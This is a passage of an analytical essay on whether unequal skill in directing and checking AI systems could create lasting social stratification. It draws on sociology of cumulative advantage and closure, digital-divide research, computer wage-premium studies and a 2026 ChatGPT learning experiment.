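# Unequal skill in directing AI and lasting social stratification

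## What would count as lasting stratification by AI skill?

Two people can give the same AI system the same task and get results of different quality. Suppose two analysts at one company each ask the same model why sales fell last quarter. The first types a single sentence and forwards the answer to his manager. The second uploads the sales records, tells the model which product lines the company closed during the year, asks for the change by region, and sends a table back to the model when its columns do not add up. Her analysis is better, although both had the same tool and the same amount of time. Stratification by AI skill would exist if differences like this one sorted people into lasting ranks of income, position and esteem. Whether they do is an open question, and it is hard to answer partly because it combines several claims that need different evidence.

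### Directing and verifying

The second analyst used both directing skill and verification skill. Directing skill is the ability to get a wanted result from an AI system by setting goals, giving context, dividing the work and revising instructions. Verification skill is the ability to judge whether the system's output is correct and fit for its purpose. She was directing when she supplied the list of closed product lines, and verifying when she noticed the columns. A person can have one skill without the other. Someone might get a fluent legal memo from a model but be unable to tell that one of the cases in it does not exist, while a retired judge might spot the invented case at once but never manage to get a usable memo.

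Access is separate from both skills. It covers whether a person has an AI system, which one, and whether an employer allows it for the task. If the second analyst had paid for a stronger model, her better analysis would not be evidence of skill. Researchers who studied computers and the internet made a similar distinction between a first-level digital divide in access, a second-level divide in skill and how people use the technology, and a third-level divide in the benefits they get from it.

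Expertise in the subject of the task is harder to separate from skill in directing AI. Much of checking AI output probably depends on knowledge people had before language models existed, such as an accountant's knowledge that columns should reconcile. If good accountants get good results from AI only because they are good accountants, AI may raise or lower the price of accounting knowledge, but it has not created a new basis for ranking people.

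### Spread and rank

Stratification is a ranking of people by resources or esteem in which positions persist and are hard to leave. It requires more than differences in performance or income. Differences in performance need not even lead to differences in income. For example, an employer who pays everyone in a grade the same salary keeps the gain from a better analyst's work or passes it on to customers.

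Two firms can have the same inequality in any single year but very different inequality over time. Suppose four workers at one firm receive yearly bonuses of $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000, and each worker gets the same bonus every year. A second firm pays the same four bonuses, but the workers rotate, so each receives every bonus once in four years. Over those four years, workers' totals at the first firm range from $16,000 to $40,000, while everyone at the second receives $28,000. Researchers who measure people only once in an experiment therefore can't tell whether the gap they find is lasting, however wide it is.

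### How a lead lasts

The best-known account of how a lead becomes lasting comes from the sociology of science. Robert K. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) describes cumulative advantage, in which people who start with better training, a better position or more resources gain further advantages, and the gaps widen until some other process counteracts them. The Matthew effect, which Merton named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, is this process applied to credit. Eminent scientists receive far more recognition than unknown ones for a given contribution.

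Merton's example is a pair of papers that the biologists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby wrote together and published back to back, alternating the order of their names. Scientists cited the paper with Hubby as senior author about 310 times and the one with Lewontin as senior author about 525 times. Lewontin was already well known to the population geneticists who read both, and he and Hubby attributed the difference to that. The comparison is imperfect because one paper described a method and the other its results. Merton also cites a better comparison, Stephen Cole's study of physicists, which found that among papers of roughly equal quality, as judged by later citations, those by authors with higher reputations gained recognition faster.

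An advantage in AI skill could compound, meaning that having it now raises the chance of gaining more of it later. A worker known for using AI well may get the interesting projects and a larger budget for models, which give her practice that makes her better still.

Merton did not think such processes run without limit. Harvard, Columbia and Rockefeller had about a third of the American Nobel laureates, and he asked why they had not gathered nearly all of them. He speculated that ambitious young scientists leave to avoid being overshadowed by their mentors, that poorer universities concentrate their limited money in a few strong departments, and that governments deliberately spread their grants. The data he had were mixed. Paul Allison and John Stewart compared about two thousand American scientists of different career ages and found that inequality in both publications and citations was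 greater among the older ones. Allison and two other colleagues later followed cohorts of chemists and biochemists over time and found that inequality grew with age in publications but not in citation rates. An advantage can evidently grow on one measure but not on another, which is a reason to look at income, position and esteem separately.

There is a further trap in the word "advantage". Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, separate what happens to one person over time from what happens to the distance between people. They describe each person's status as a list of numbers *S* (education, income, occupation) and follow the distance between two people, whom they call Adam and Eve:

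*d*ₜ = ‖*S*ₜ(Adam) − *S*ₜ(Eve)‖

Both can gain whether *d* grows or shrinks, so a finding that AI users earn more than they did last year does not establish anything about rank. The criterion is whether the process is "capable of magnifying small differences over time" and makes it hard for those behind to catch up. Bask and Bask take the quoted phrase from a 2006 review by the sociologists Thomas DiPrete and Gregory Eirich. A process can meet this criterion even if there is a ceiling on how far anyone can rise.

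Much of the compounding would have to happen at work. Van Dijk and colleagues found theoretical support for nine mechanisms through which early inequality might accumulate there, but noted that little is known about the role workplaces actually play.

A lead can also last because the people who hold it shut others out. This is social closure, in which a group restricts an opportunity to its own members, for example through credentials or networks. The idea comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. His *Open & Closed Relationships* gives examples that include a caste, a guild and a group of stock exchange brokers. Weber noticed that such a group may still let its members compete quite freely for whatever it monopolises. If AI specialists were ever licensed, then, fierce competition among them would not show that the occupation was open to outsiders.

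Charles Tilly carried the idea further in his 1998 book *Durable Inequality*, which traces lasting inequality to four mechanisms. Exploitation is when people who control a resource keep part of the value that others produce with it. Opportunity hoarding is when a group keeps a valuable resource to itself. Emulation is the copying of unequal arrangements from one organisation to another, and adaptation is the growth of routines and friendships around them until even the people they disadvantage have reasons to keep them going. Grusky, in *Book Review of Durable Inequality (by Charles Tilly)*, gives an example of hoarding. News of job openings travels through networks that divide along lines such as ethnicity or sex, managers hire through those networks because it is cheap, and one group of immigrants ends up filling one trade. Nobody needs to intend this result. Replying to his critics in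 *Errors, Durable and Otherwise*, Tilly (2000) stressed that people who create such divisions are usually trying to solve some other organisational problem. He also counted inheritance within families as a form of hoarding. Grusky thought that hoarding was largely Weber's closure under a new name, and one term can cover both here.

Tilly also raises the most awkward objection to any account based on skill. *Durable inequalities* (2012), a commentary on the book, quotes his claim that these mechanisms have produced most of the inequality that historians usually credit to individual capacity or enterprise. Applied to AI, this might mean that people are considered "good with AI" partly because they already have the right job, degree or acquaintances. The claim is sweeping, and Tilly conceded that the book's examples illustrated it but were not strong evidence for it. It is still a rival explanation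 to take seriously. The polling company Gallup found in 2026 that American employees who use AI at work report gains in speed and creativity. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reported that those employees are also more likely to hold good jobs already. If users earn more than non-users, the effect of having a better job to begin with could easily be mistaken for a return to skill.

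### Four tests

Together these ideas yield four conditions that AI skill would have to meet before it could be the basis of a lasting hierarchy.

1. Difference: people with equal access to the same AI system get different results from it, and expertise in the subject does not account for the whole gap.
2. Payoff: the better users earn more, reach better positions or win more esteem because of the skill.
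3. Persistence: people who lead now still lead years later, or lead by more.
4. Closure: those ahead can pass the advantage on to their children, protégés or colleagues, or can defend it against newcomers.

Each condition needs its own kind of evidence. An experiment in which everyone uses the same model can establish difference. Establishing payoff requires data on wages and careers, with schooling and previous job held constant, because otherwise Tilly's explanation fits just as well. To establish persistence, researchers have to follow the same individuals over time, since a fresh sample each year would miss how people trade places in the second imaginary firm. Even these data may not reveal the cause, because a fixed difference in talent and a compounding lead can produce identical earnings records. The cause matters because early help can stop a small lead from compounding but would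 do much less about a fixed difference in talent.

The closure test is the most open to dispute. Suppose the first people to master AI keep their lead until they retire, but their children start level with everyone else's. Some would already call that stratification, and people who spent their careers at the bottom would take little comfort from its lasting only one generation. But an advantage that any newcomer can acquire in a two-week course is unlikely to last even that long, so the definition has to consider who can learn the skill and who gets the chance to.

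Merton's work suggests one way that opportunity can narrow without anyone being deliberately excluded. He argued that schools and universities reward precocity, and that this does the most harm to late developers from poor families. A slow starter with well-off parents tends to stay in education long enough to develop, while a poorer one drops out. It is hard to know how many late developers there are, because those who never got the chance to develop can't be counted. In one sample of 120 university physicists, thirty had begun their careers slowly, and five of those thirty later became highly productive. Merton called it a matter of judgement whether to describe that as "only" five or "as many as" five. If employers sort staff early into those who seem good with AI and those who don't, they could lose late developers in the same way.

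### How many people use AI at work

Most working people have only recently begun to use AI regularly, or have not begun. Gallup first asked American employees about AI use in 2023, when 21% used it at work at least occasionally (North State Journal, *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll*, 2026). The 2025 figures below are from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, and the 2026 figures are from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker.

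| US employees who use AI at work | Second quarter 2025 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 40% | 45% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 19% | 23% | 32% |
| Daily | 8% | 10% | 16% |

Daily use has doubled in little more than a year, yet 47% of employees still use AI less than a few times a year or never. The levels depend on the survey. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% use AI at least weekly, based on a study that Gallup ran with two workforce organisations. That is lower than the tracker's 32%, even though "at least weekly" is a looser standard than the tracker's.

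Surveys find lower rates of AI use among businesses than among people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. By late 2026 the Census figure had reached 25.0%, which was 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months before, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover any business function, so figures from before then are not directly comparable.

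Large firms are more likely to adopt AI, which explains part of the gap between the two kinds of count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper on the winter of 2025–26, reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Workers used AI for their own tasks in 23% of firms, sometimes where the firm itself had not adopted it. Most of this use was narrow, with 65% of firms limiting it to three or fewer kinds of task, chiefly writing, analysing documents and looking things up.

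Access is also very unequal. Gallup finds that 44% of employees in technology use AI daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries it tracks. Only 49% of employees say their organisation has integrated AI. In those organisations, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI use are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. Differences in industry and manager will therefore explain some of the apparent skill gap between workers.

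Most users also haven't seen much change in the kind of work they do. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort. In organisations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees see a positive effect on their productivity, and 14% strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done. These are self-reports, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, but the answers are consistent with AI mostly speeding up existing jobs. Many of the workers who use AI every day have done so for less than two years, which is long enough to measure differences in skill and perhaps some early effects on pay, but too short to show whether the same people stay ahead.

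## What did computer and internet skills do to inequality?

Well before they had personal computers, people worried that new sources of information would widen inequality. Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970), three researchers at the University of Minnesota, argued in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* that the news media were already having this effect. According to their knowledge gap hypothesis, as more information about a topic reaches a society through the mass media, people of higher socioeconomic status absorb it faster than people of lower status, so the gap in knowledge between them tends to grow. The gap can grow even if everyone learns something.

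They gave several reasons to expect this. Educated people tend to read better, follow the news more, and have more acquaintances to discuss it with. Newspapers, which carried most science and public affairs news at the time, wrote mainly for them. Educated people also start with more knowledge of most topics, and this advantage can compound because what someone learns from one article makes the next easier to follow.

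Their most striking evidence came from opinion polls. Between 1949 and 1965 pollsters repeatedly asked Americans whether people would reach the moon in the foreseeable future. The share who thought so rose from under 20% to over 80% among the college-educated, but reached only 38% among people with a grade-school education. A newspaper strike in 1959 allowed a test of the reverse effect, that taking the news away should narrow the gap. After a week without papers, college-educated people in the affected town correctly answered 4.51 of 11 questions about current events on average, against 4.07 for people with a high-school education. In a nearby town that still had its newspaper, the scores were 5.46 and 4.38, a gap more than twice as wide. But the second town was also smaller, less industrial and better off, and nobody had tested either town before the strike.

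Tichenor and colleagues also ran an experiment in Minneapolis and St. Paul. They asked 600 adults to read two science articles each and say what they remembered. The scientists and other sources quoted in the articles judged whether the answers were accurate. In all four comparisons, education predicted understanding better for topics that had already received a lot of publicity than for those that had received less. The differences were modest. The largest was between correlations of 0.28 and 0.12, each based on fewer than a hundred readers, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

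Later research supports the hypothesis more strongly than this experiment does. Lind and Boomgaarden (2019), in *What we do and don't know*, combined studies published between 1966 and 2018 and found support for the central claim that more media information widens the gap. Print and especially online media appeared to widen gaps, while television seemed only to maintain them. Tichenor and colleagues had hoped that television might be a "knowledge leveler", because watching it depended less on education than reading a newspaper did.

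A gap in knowledge of a single fact can still close. After the moon landing of July 1969, almost everyone knew that people could reach the moon, and the educated had nothing more to learn on that point. Tichenor and colleagues thought such cases were rare because the media usually drop a topic before slower learners catch up. This reasoning is harder to apply to skill with a technology, because the technology keeps changing, and so does the most that anyone can do with it.

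### Three levels of the digital divide

When Americans began to speak of a "digital divide" in the 1990s, they mostly meant the gap between people who had computers and internet connections and people who did not. Researchers now call this the first-level digital divide. In *Digital Divide*, the Dutch communication scientist Jan van Dijk dates the turning point in rich countries to about 2000–2002, when access among high-income households was close to saturation and poorer households began to catch up. Researchers then started asking what people could do with a connection.

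The second-level divide concerns these skills and uses, and the third-level divide concerns the benefits. Suppose one job seeker has no internet connection, another has a connection but can't find the vacancies or fill in the forms, and a third sends good applications, but the employers hire friends of their existing staff. Better computer skills would help only the second. A gap in benefits can therefore persist after a gap in skill has closed, which is one reason to be careful with studies that infer skill from benefits.

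*A Pandemic for the Good of Digital Literacy?* (2025) describes a recurring pattern in which younger, male and better-educated people have more sophisticated digital skills than older, female and less-educated people. The gap between men and women depends heavily on how researchers measure skill.

### Watching people search the web

*Second-Level Digital Divide* (Hargittai 2002), the study that gave the second-level divide its name, measured skill by watching people use the internet. In 2001, Hargittai randomly sampled 54 internet users from the suburbs of one New Jersey county and brought them to a university computer. Participants had to go online at least once a month for something other than email. Each could choose a PC or a Mac and a familiar browser. Hargittai sat behind them without helping while a program recorded the screen.

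She asked them to find five things: local cultural events, music they could listen to online, tax forms, art by children, and a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion. She set no time limit. When people said they couldn't do a task, she urged them to keep trying, and moved on only when they had said so several times or looked frustrated.

Of the 54 participants, 27 completed all five tasks, 17 completed four, and ten completed between one and three. Nearly everyone found music and tax forms (94% each), but only 61% found a site comparing the candidates. The differences in speed were larger. Among the 27 who completed every task, the fastest took 2.5 minutes in total and the slowest took 30.3, about twelve times as long. All the participants had internet access and used the same connection, and finding a tax form requires little knowledge of tax.

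Some of the difficulties were very basic. *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2001), an earlier draft with a slightly larger sample and a longer list of tasks, describes people who barely knew what the browser's Back button was and people who had never heard of a search engine. Several typed their search terms without spaces, and one explained that you are not supposed to use spaces on the web.

Age made a large difference. People in their twenties spent an average of 8.2 minutes on the five tasks, and people aged 70 or over spent 24.4. Men and women did about equally well. Education had no clear effect. People with graduate degrees took 12.0 minutes, college graduates took 18.4, and people with no degree took 10.4. Some of the people without degrees were students still earning them. Leaving students out raises that group's average to 12.9 minutes, but it then covers only eight people, who were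 also younger than the graduates. Van Dijk cites this study to support his view that education is the most important influence on digital skill. The New Jersey figures give that view little support, though the later performance tests he also cites may support it.

For the question of lasting ranks, the most useful comparison is between newcomers and people who had been online for years.

| Years since first using the internet | People | Average tasks completed, out of 5 | Average minutes on all tasks | Average age |
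|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 11 | 3.18 | 19.6 | 52 |
| 3–6 | 19 | 4.47 | 14.3 | 41 |
| 7 or more | 24 | 4.50 | 10.6 | 40 |

People with three to six years' experience completed as many tasks as the veterans, although they took longer. If practice explains this, newcomers catch up within a few years in the tasks they can complete, and take longer to catch up in speed. But the newcomers were more than a decade older on average, so age could account for much of their difficulty. Hargittai also observed each person only once, so she couldn't tell whether the eleven newcomers improved. She thought that they might learn with time, or that frustration might lead them to use the web less and keep their skills low, which would compound their disadvantage.

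### Van Dijk's loop

Van Dijk has set out a fuller theory of how a gap in digital skill could become part of a lasting hierarchy. He calls it resources and appropriation theory, and its core is a causal loop:

1. Inequalities between categories of people produce an unequal distribution of resources. The categories may be personal, such as age, sex or health, or positional, such as occupation, education, household or country.
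2. Unequal resources cause unequal access to digital technology.
3. The characteristics of the technology itself also affect who gets access.
4. Unequal access leads to unequal participation in society, for example in work, politics and social life.
5. Unequal participation reinforces the inequalities between categories and the unequal distribution of resources.

This theory defines "access" unusually broadly, as a sequence in which a person wants to use the technology, obtains it, learns the skills and then uses it. A clerk and a warehouse worker of equal ability might go through these stages quite differently. The clerk gets a computer because her job requires one, and colleagues show her how to use it. She looks for vacancies online and finds a better job, which brings a better computer and more skilled colleagues. The warehouse worker has less reason to start and no colleague nearby to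 ask for help.

Van Dijk explicitly draws on Charles Tilly's account of opportunity hoarding, which attributes inequality to relations between groups. Managers, for instance, adopt a new technology first, keep its opportunities for themselves and strengthen their position over their staff. Skill is one step in a process that begins and ends with social position, so the theory gives limited support to the hope of reducing inequality through training alone. *Digital divide* (Ireland and Lestari, 2025), a literature review for Cambridge's publishing and examinations business, likewise describes a circle in which social inequality limits access to technology and the resulting digital inequality entrenches social inequality.

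The links in the loop have very unequal support. Researchers have found many correlations between social position and access, but they have studied the effects of access much less. Van Dijk wrote in 2017 that his field had concentrated on the causes of unequal access and had often simply assumed that people without access would suffer for it. To test the final link, from participation back to social position, researchers would need to follow people for years.

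The theory also leaves open where the process ends. Van Dijk takes two competing predictions from the political scientist Pippa Norris. Under normalisation, prices fall, the technology becomes easier to use, and nearly everyone ends up with it. Under stratification, people in higher positions stay ahead because they keep moving to newer and more expensive versions. Basic access in rich countries has looked more like normalisation. In surveys from around 2000, half of the people without a connection refused to get one. By 2012, 96% of the Dutch population wanted access.

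People with more education used to spend more time online, but van Deursen (2014) reported from a Dutch survey that people with little education now spent more hours a day online in their spare time. By then the difference lay in what people did online. Van Dijk reports that people with higher education used the internet more for work, careers and study, and people with less education used it more for entertainment, shopping and messages. He expected this usage gap to outlast the gaps by age and sex. It may not be a gap in skill, however, because someone who watches films in the evening may be able to look for a course but have no employer who would pay more for it.

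### Who benefits from being online

Researchers have studied the benefits of internet use mainly in the Netherlands, because almost everyone there is online and differences in basic access explain little. In *Investigating Outcomes of Online Engagement*, Van Deursen, van Dijk and Helsper used a representative 2013 survey of the Dutch population. They asked people yes-or-no questions about what they had gained from the internet, such as whether they had found a job through it, met a friend, discovered a party to vote for or learned which hospital was best. Young and highly educated people reported more benefits in total. Men and women reported about the same number, except in politics, where men reported more.

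Van Deursen and Helsper (2015) named this kind of inequality in *The third-level digital divide*. They concluded that people of higher social status benefited more from the internet because of what they achieved with it, not how extensively they used it. This agrees with the finding about spare-time hours and suggests that heavy use does not necessarily mean a group is catching up.

In *The Compoundness and Sequentiality of Digital Inequality*, Van Deursen, Helsper and colleagues (2017) distinguished two ways digital disadvantages may be linked. Exclusion is compound if people who lack one digital skill also tend to lack others, or if people who gain little in one area of life also gain little in another. It is sequential if a lack of skill leads to less use, and less use leads to fewer benefits. The researchers surveyed 1,101 Dutch internet users in November 2014, covering the economic,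 cultural, social and personal domains.

They found both patterns. People who rated their basic operating skills higher also tended to rate themselves higher at finding information, dealing with people online and creating content. In their statistical models, these skills predicted particular uses, and those uses predicted benefits. Creative skills, such as making a website or editing a video, predicted every kind of economic use in the survey, while social skills predicted none. Basic skills may have come to matter less because they no longer distinguished people much. By 2014 nearly everyone could open a new tab, and people rated their operating skills 4.40 on average on a five-point scale, compared with only 3.00 for creative skills.

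Disadvantage varied by domain. Every kind of benefit correlated with every other, but the correlations ranged from 0.15, between educational and political benefits, to 0.75, between the two kinds of cultural benefit. Older people reported less on nearly every measure. Less-educated people were behind mainly in operating and information skills and in economic uses and benefits. Disabled people reported more personal uses and a stronger sense of belonging gained online. Education and age also predicted uses and benefits with skill held constant, so skill accounted for only part of the advantage.

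Most uses correlated more strongly with the corresponding benefit than with any other. The correlation was 0.71 for education, 0.68 for employment and 0.49 for buying and selling goods. These correlations are this strong partly because Van Deursen and colleagues scored a benefit as zero for anyone who had never tried the corresponding use. That is reasonable, since someone who has never looked at an online course can't have earned a certificate from one, but it guarantees some correlation between use and benefit even if people who do try a use gain nothing more from doing it often or well.

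All of the answers were self-reports. People judged their own skills, recalled how often they did things, and decided whether they agreed with statements such as "I found a job online that I could not have found offline," which few people can know about their own job. Skill is also hard to report accurately. According to van Dijk, men rated their digital skills higher than women did in pretest questionnaires, but no performance test up to 2017 had found a difference between them. In the 2017 survey, men also scored higher on operating and creative skills, while women scored higher on finding information. Some of the male advantage in the standard summary of digital skill probably reflects greater confidence rather than greater skill.

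The Dutch surveys were also cross-sectional, meaning that they measured each person at one time. Van Deursen and colleagues interpreted their results as support for stratification and for what they call amplification, in which the internet magnifies existing offline inequalities. The results are compatible with that interpretation, but equally compatible with a gap that was fixed or had been shrinking for ten years, because a survey taken over two weeks can't measure how the gap changed. The researchers asked for longitudinal research.

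### Do computers raise wages, or do well-paid people get computers?

Economists studied the payoff earlier and with better data on earnings. *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger, 1991) compared American workers who used a computer at work with otherwise similar workers who did not. The version published in 1993 became the standard reference. Computer users earned roughly 10% to 15% more. The growth in computer use during the 1980s could account for between a third and a half of the increase in the rate of return to education (the extra earnings from each additional year of schooling). Occupations in which computer use grew quickly also had faster wage growth.

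A premium of 10% to 15% is about what a year or two of extra schooling might bring, and it was tempting to read it as the value of computer skill. Whether it is depends on how workers came to have computers. A simple version of the wage equation shows the problem:

ln *w* = *βC* + *γX* + *a* + *e*

Here *w* is a worker's hourly wage, and *C* is 1 if she uses a computer at work and 0 if she doesn't. *X* stands for what the survey records about her, such as schooling and experience, *a* for lasting traits that affect her pay but aren't in the survey, and *e* for luck. The researcher wants to estimate *β*, the effect of using a computer. But comparing users and non-users with the same *X* gives, on average, *β* plus the difference in *a* between the groups. If employers give computers to people they would have paid well anyway, that difference is positive and the estimate is too high.

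Suppose a firm has 100 workers whom its managers trust with difficult work and 100 whom they don't. All 200 have the same schooling and experience. The firm pays the trusted workers $24 an hour and the others $20, whether or not they use a computer. Managers then give computers to 80 of the trusted workers and 20 of the others. The average computer user earns $23.20 and the average non-user $20.80. A researcher who can't observe trust will find that computer users earn 11.5% more, which is within Krueger's range, even though the firm pays nothing extra for computer skills.

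Krueger knew about the problem. He relied mainly on the Current Population Survey, the US government's regular household survey, and added a second survey that had followed high-school students. He also tried several statistical models to correct for unobserved differences, but it was unclear whether such corrections had removed enough of *a*.

In *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1997), John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke tested whether workers who used computers earned more because of their computer skills. They used three large German surveys that asked workers about many tools besides computers. The German wage premium for using a computer was very similar to the American one, but the same method also produced large premiums for using a calculator, a telephone, or a pen or pencil, and for working while sitting down. Almost every German worker could use a pencil, so employers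 had no reason to pay extra for that skill. People who used pencils at work must have tended to hold better-paid kinds of jobs, and the computer premium could have the same explanation.

Some of the computer premium may still have been real, because computer skill was scarce in the 1980s and pencil skill was not. DiNardo and Pischke showed that comparing users with non-users could not establish how much of it was real. A separate critique, *Computers and the Wage Structure*, also concluded that estimates like Krueger's were too high. It added that most of the growth in American wage inequality since 1979 took place in the early 1980s, which is early for computers to have been the main cause.

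Computers could also have increased inequality even if employers paid nothing extra for computer skill. According to NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, a summary of work by David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Krueger, the spread of computers may explain 30% to 50% of the extra growth in demand for more-skilled workers since 1970. "More-skilled" largely means better educated. If an engineer's designs become more valuable because software can test them, the engineer gains from computers even if every other engineer can use the software equally well.

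### Stronger evidence on pay

Three later studies did more to deal with selection. Paul DiMaggio and Bart Bonikowski's *Make Money Surfing the Web?* (2008) used the Current Population Survey to follow the same American workers over 13 months, around the end of the internet boom. It compared growth in earnings, which removes much of the bias from internet users having higher wages to begin with. Users' earnings grew faster. The association was strongest for people who used the internet at work, but it also held for people who used it only at home, whom no employer had selected by giving them a connection. DiMaggio and Bonikowski suggested that home users might have had better information about jobs, or that familiarity with a fashionable technology might have impressed employers. Neither explanation would mean that skill had made workers produce more per hour. Comparing growth rates also doesn't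 rule out the possibility that ambitious people both went online early and got faster raises.

*The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (2015), by Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad, comes closer to an experiment. The Norwegian government had limited funds and expanded broadband gradually, so some firms could get it earlier than similar firms elsewhere for reasons that had little to do with the firms themselves. When firms adopted broadband, skilled workers became more productive and did better in the labour market, while unskilled workers did worse. Broadband seemed to help skilled workers with non-routine, abstract tasks and to replace unskilled workers in routine ones. This is good evidence that broadband amplified an advantage skilled workers already had. But the researchers classified workers by education and did not test how well they used the internet.

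In *Returns to ICT Skills* (2021), Oliver Falck, Alexandra Heimisch-Roecker and Simon Wiederhold estimated the effect of digital skill itself on wages. They used an international assessment in which adults in 19 countries solved problems on a computer, so the scores did not depend on people's opinions of their own ability. To deal with selection, they used differences in internet availability that individuals had not chosen. In parts of Germany, for example, the layout of the old telephone network made early broadband difficult to provide. People in places with better availability had more opportunity to practise. One standard deviation more skill raised wages by about 8% across the countries and by almost twice that in Germany. Internet availability did not predict people's literacy or numeracy, which suggests that the method isolated digital skill from general ability.

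It would be hard to explain both that last check and the size of the effect by selection alone, but the method assumes that internet availability affects wages only through people's skills. The Norwegian results are a reason to be cautious about that assumption, since broadband changed wages there by changing what firms could do. This objection is weaker, though still relevant, because workers often live in one place and work in another.

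### How internet skill fares on the four tests

People differ widely in internet skill. Hargittai's volunteers had the same machines, connection and tasks, but their results varied enormously, even on tasks that required no special knowledge. Internet skill probably also raises wages, though the evidence for this comes mostly from the study by Falck and colleagues. Krueger's premium isn't enough to establish it alone, and the Norwegian gains went to more educated workers. Even if a skill raises wages by several percent, it can still account for only a small part of the gap between rich and poor.

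The evidence on whether early leads last is much weaker. None of these studies tested the same people's internet skill repeatedly over a career. DiMaggio and Bonikowski followed individuals, but only for 13 months. People with three years' experience online had almost caught up with veterans at completing Hargittai's tasks, but the knowledge gap research gives reasons to expect the better educated to keep pulling ahead on whatever is new. Specific technical skills can also lose their value as the technology changes, which would cut some early leads short.

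There is little sign that people with internet skills acted as a group to keep others from learning them. By 2014, 97% of the Dutch population used the internet, and anyone could learn to search it without a licence or a degree. Van Dijk does describe a subtler barrier. People acquire most digital skills through practice, with help from family, colleagues and fellow students, so a person whose acquaintances lack the skills has fewer chances to learn. This could reproduce inequality across generations, but the advantage would come from family and the workplace, which help with many things besides the internet. On present evidence, internet skills were useful within a hierarchy that education, occupation and age had already done much to shape.

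### How far the comparison extends to AI

In 2001, people had to adapt to the software to use the web. Those who left out the spaces between search terms got bad results, and search engines could not generate questions to clarify what they were trying to do. A language model can usually interpret the same query without the spaces. It can also generate clarifying questions, suggest a better query and explain how to use its own features. AI can therefore supply some of the skill needed to use it, which browsers and spreadsheets did only to a small extent. It would be surprising today if some people took twelve times as long as others to find a tax form using the same AI system.

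AI also weakens two of the causes that Tichenor and colleagues gave for the knowledge gap. A newspaper printed one version of an article for every reader, and those who read poorly or knew little about the topic got less from it. A chatbot can explain the same news in simpler words and fill in the background, so it might narrow the gap more than television did. It does less about differences in interest, because people still have to choose to ask about a topic.

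Failure can be harder to notice with AI than with a web search. In Hargittai's study, people who failed to find a tax form generally knew they had failed, because no form was on the screen. A person who asks a chatbot for a tax rule gets an answer whether or not it is right, and a wrong answer can look the same as a correct one. The person may then act on it, and can come away more confident than before. The internet had plenty of false pages too, but a search at least displayed several sources side by side.

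This suggests a new version of the knowledge gap hypothesis. If nearly everyone has access to AI and most people can get a fluent answer from it, better-educated people may be more likely to question the answer and put it in context, while people with less education rely on it more directly. The two groups would use the same system equally often and still end up knowing different things. The inequality would have moved from access and use to the critical evaluation of AI's answers. This argument is theoretical, and its main assumption, that schooling makes people check AI output more and not just trust themselves more, needs evidence. Van Dijk's summary of performance tests offers a loose precedent. Younger people were better at operating the internet, but middle-aged and older people were better at content skills, provided they could operate it well enough.

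Early interviews with students are consistent with the argument but don't settle it. Cheng (2026), in *Students' Experiences of Generative AI in Higher Education*, compared students at an elite and a less prestigious university in East China, using material from the summer of 2024. Students at the elite university used AI to edit essays, write code and develop research ideas, and many mentioned its errors and the need to check its answers. At the other university, more than half of those interviewed had never used generative AI, and the rest mostly used it for amusement, quick answers or basic help such as translation. Some shared a paid account with dormmates to save money. Cheng objects to treating such differences as gaps in individual skill, since the elite students also had better tools, more guidance and a university that made experimenting with AI seem legitimate. Their habit of checking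 may have come from their education, but they had also had far more chances to notice a chatbot's mistakes.

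## Is directing AI a skill of its own?

Cheng's interviews could not separate students' own skill from the tools and guidance their universities gave them. An experiment can come closer to separating them, because researchers can give everyone the same AI system and see who gains most from it. If grades and subject knowledge fully predict the gains, skill in directing AI is probably a new use of old abilities, but if they don't, it may be a separate skill.

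### Three days with ChatGPT

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, ran an experiment of this kind at Texas A&M University. They had 179 participants, mostly undergraduate engineers, learn as much as they could about large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) by studying for at least three hours a day for three days. Some were randomly assigned to study only with the free version of ChatGPT. The control group could use textbooks, YouTube, conversations with other students or anything else except language models.

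Everyone took a 15-question exam before studying and a 28-question exam afterwards. They could bring a page of notes to the second exam. Each student received $50, and the top tenth received another $150. The ChatGPT group averaged 0.56 out of 1 on the final exam, and the control group averaged 0.48. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out scores are. It remained statistically significant after Anand and Idan adjusted for earlier exam scores, grades, gender and study preferences.

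They then tested whether grades, prior knowledge, or AI Interaction Competence predicted who gained most. They define this competence as the ability to write precise prompts, filter and verify the answers, and refine requests in response, so it combines directing skill with verification skill.

The test relies on an interaction term in a regression. A simple version is:

*score* = *a* + *bT* + *cK* + *d*(*T* × *K*) + *e*

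Here *T* is 1 for students who used ChatGPT and 0 for the others, *K* is a student's competence, and *e* is everything else that affects the score. The interaction term is the product *T* × *K*. One more point of competence goes with *c* more marks among students without ChatGPT and *c* + *d* more among students with it. The gain from using ChatGPT is therefore *b* + *dK*, which depends on competence unless *d* is zero.

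Suppose competence runs from 1 to 5, *b* is −0.01 and *d* is 0.03. ChatGPT adds 0.02 to the score of the least competent student and 0.14 to the score of the most competent. A positive *d*, as here, means amplification, and a negative *d* means levelling. If *d* is zero, everyone gains equally from ChatGPT, even if competent students score far higher in both groups.

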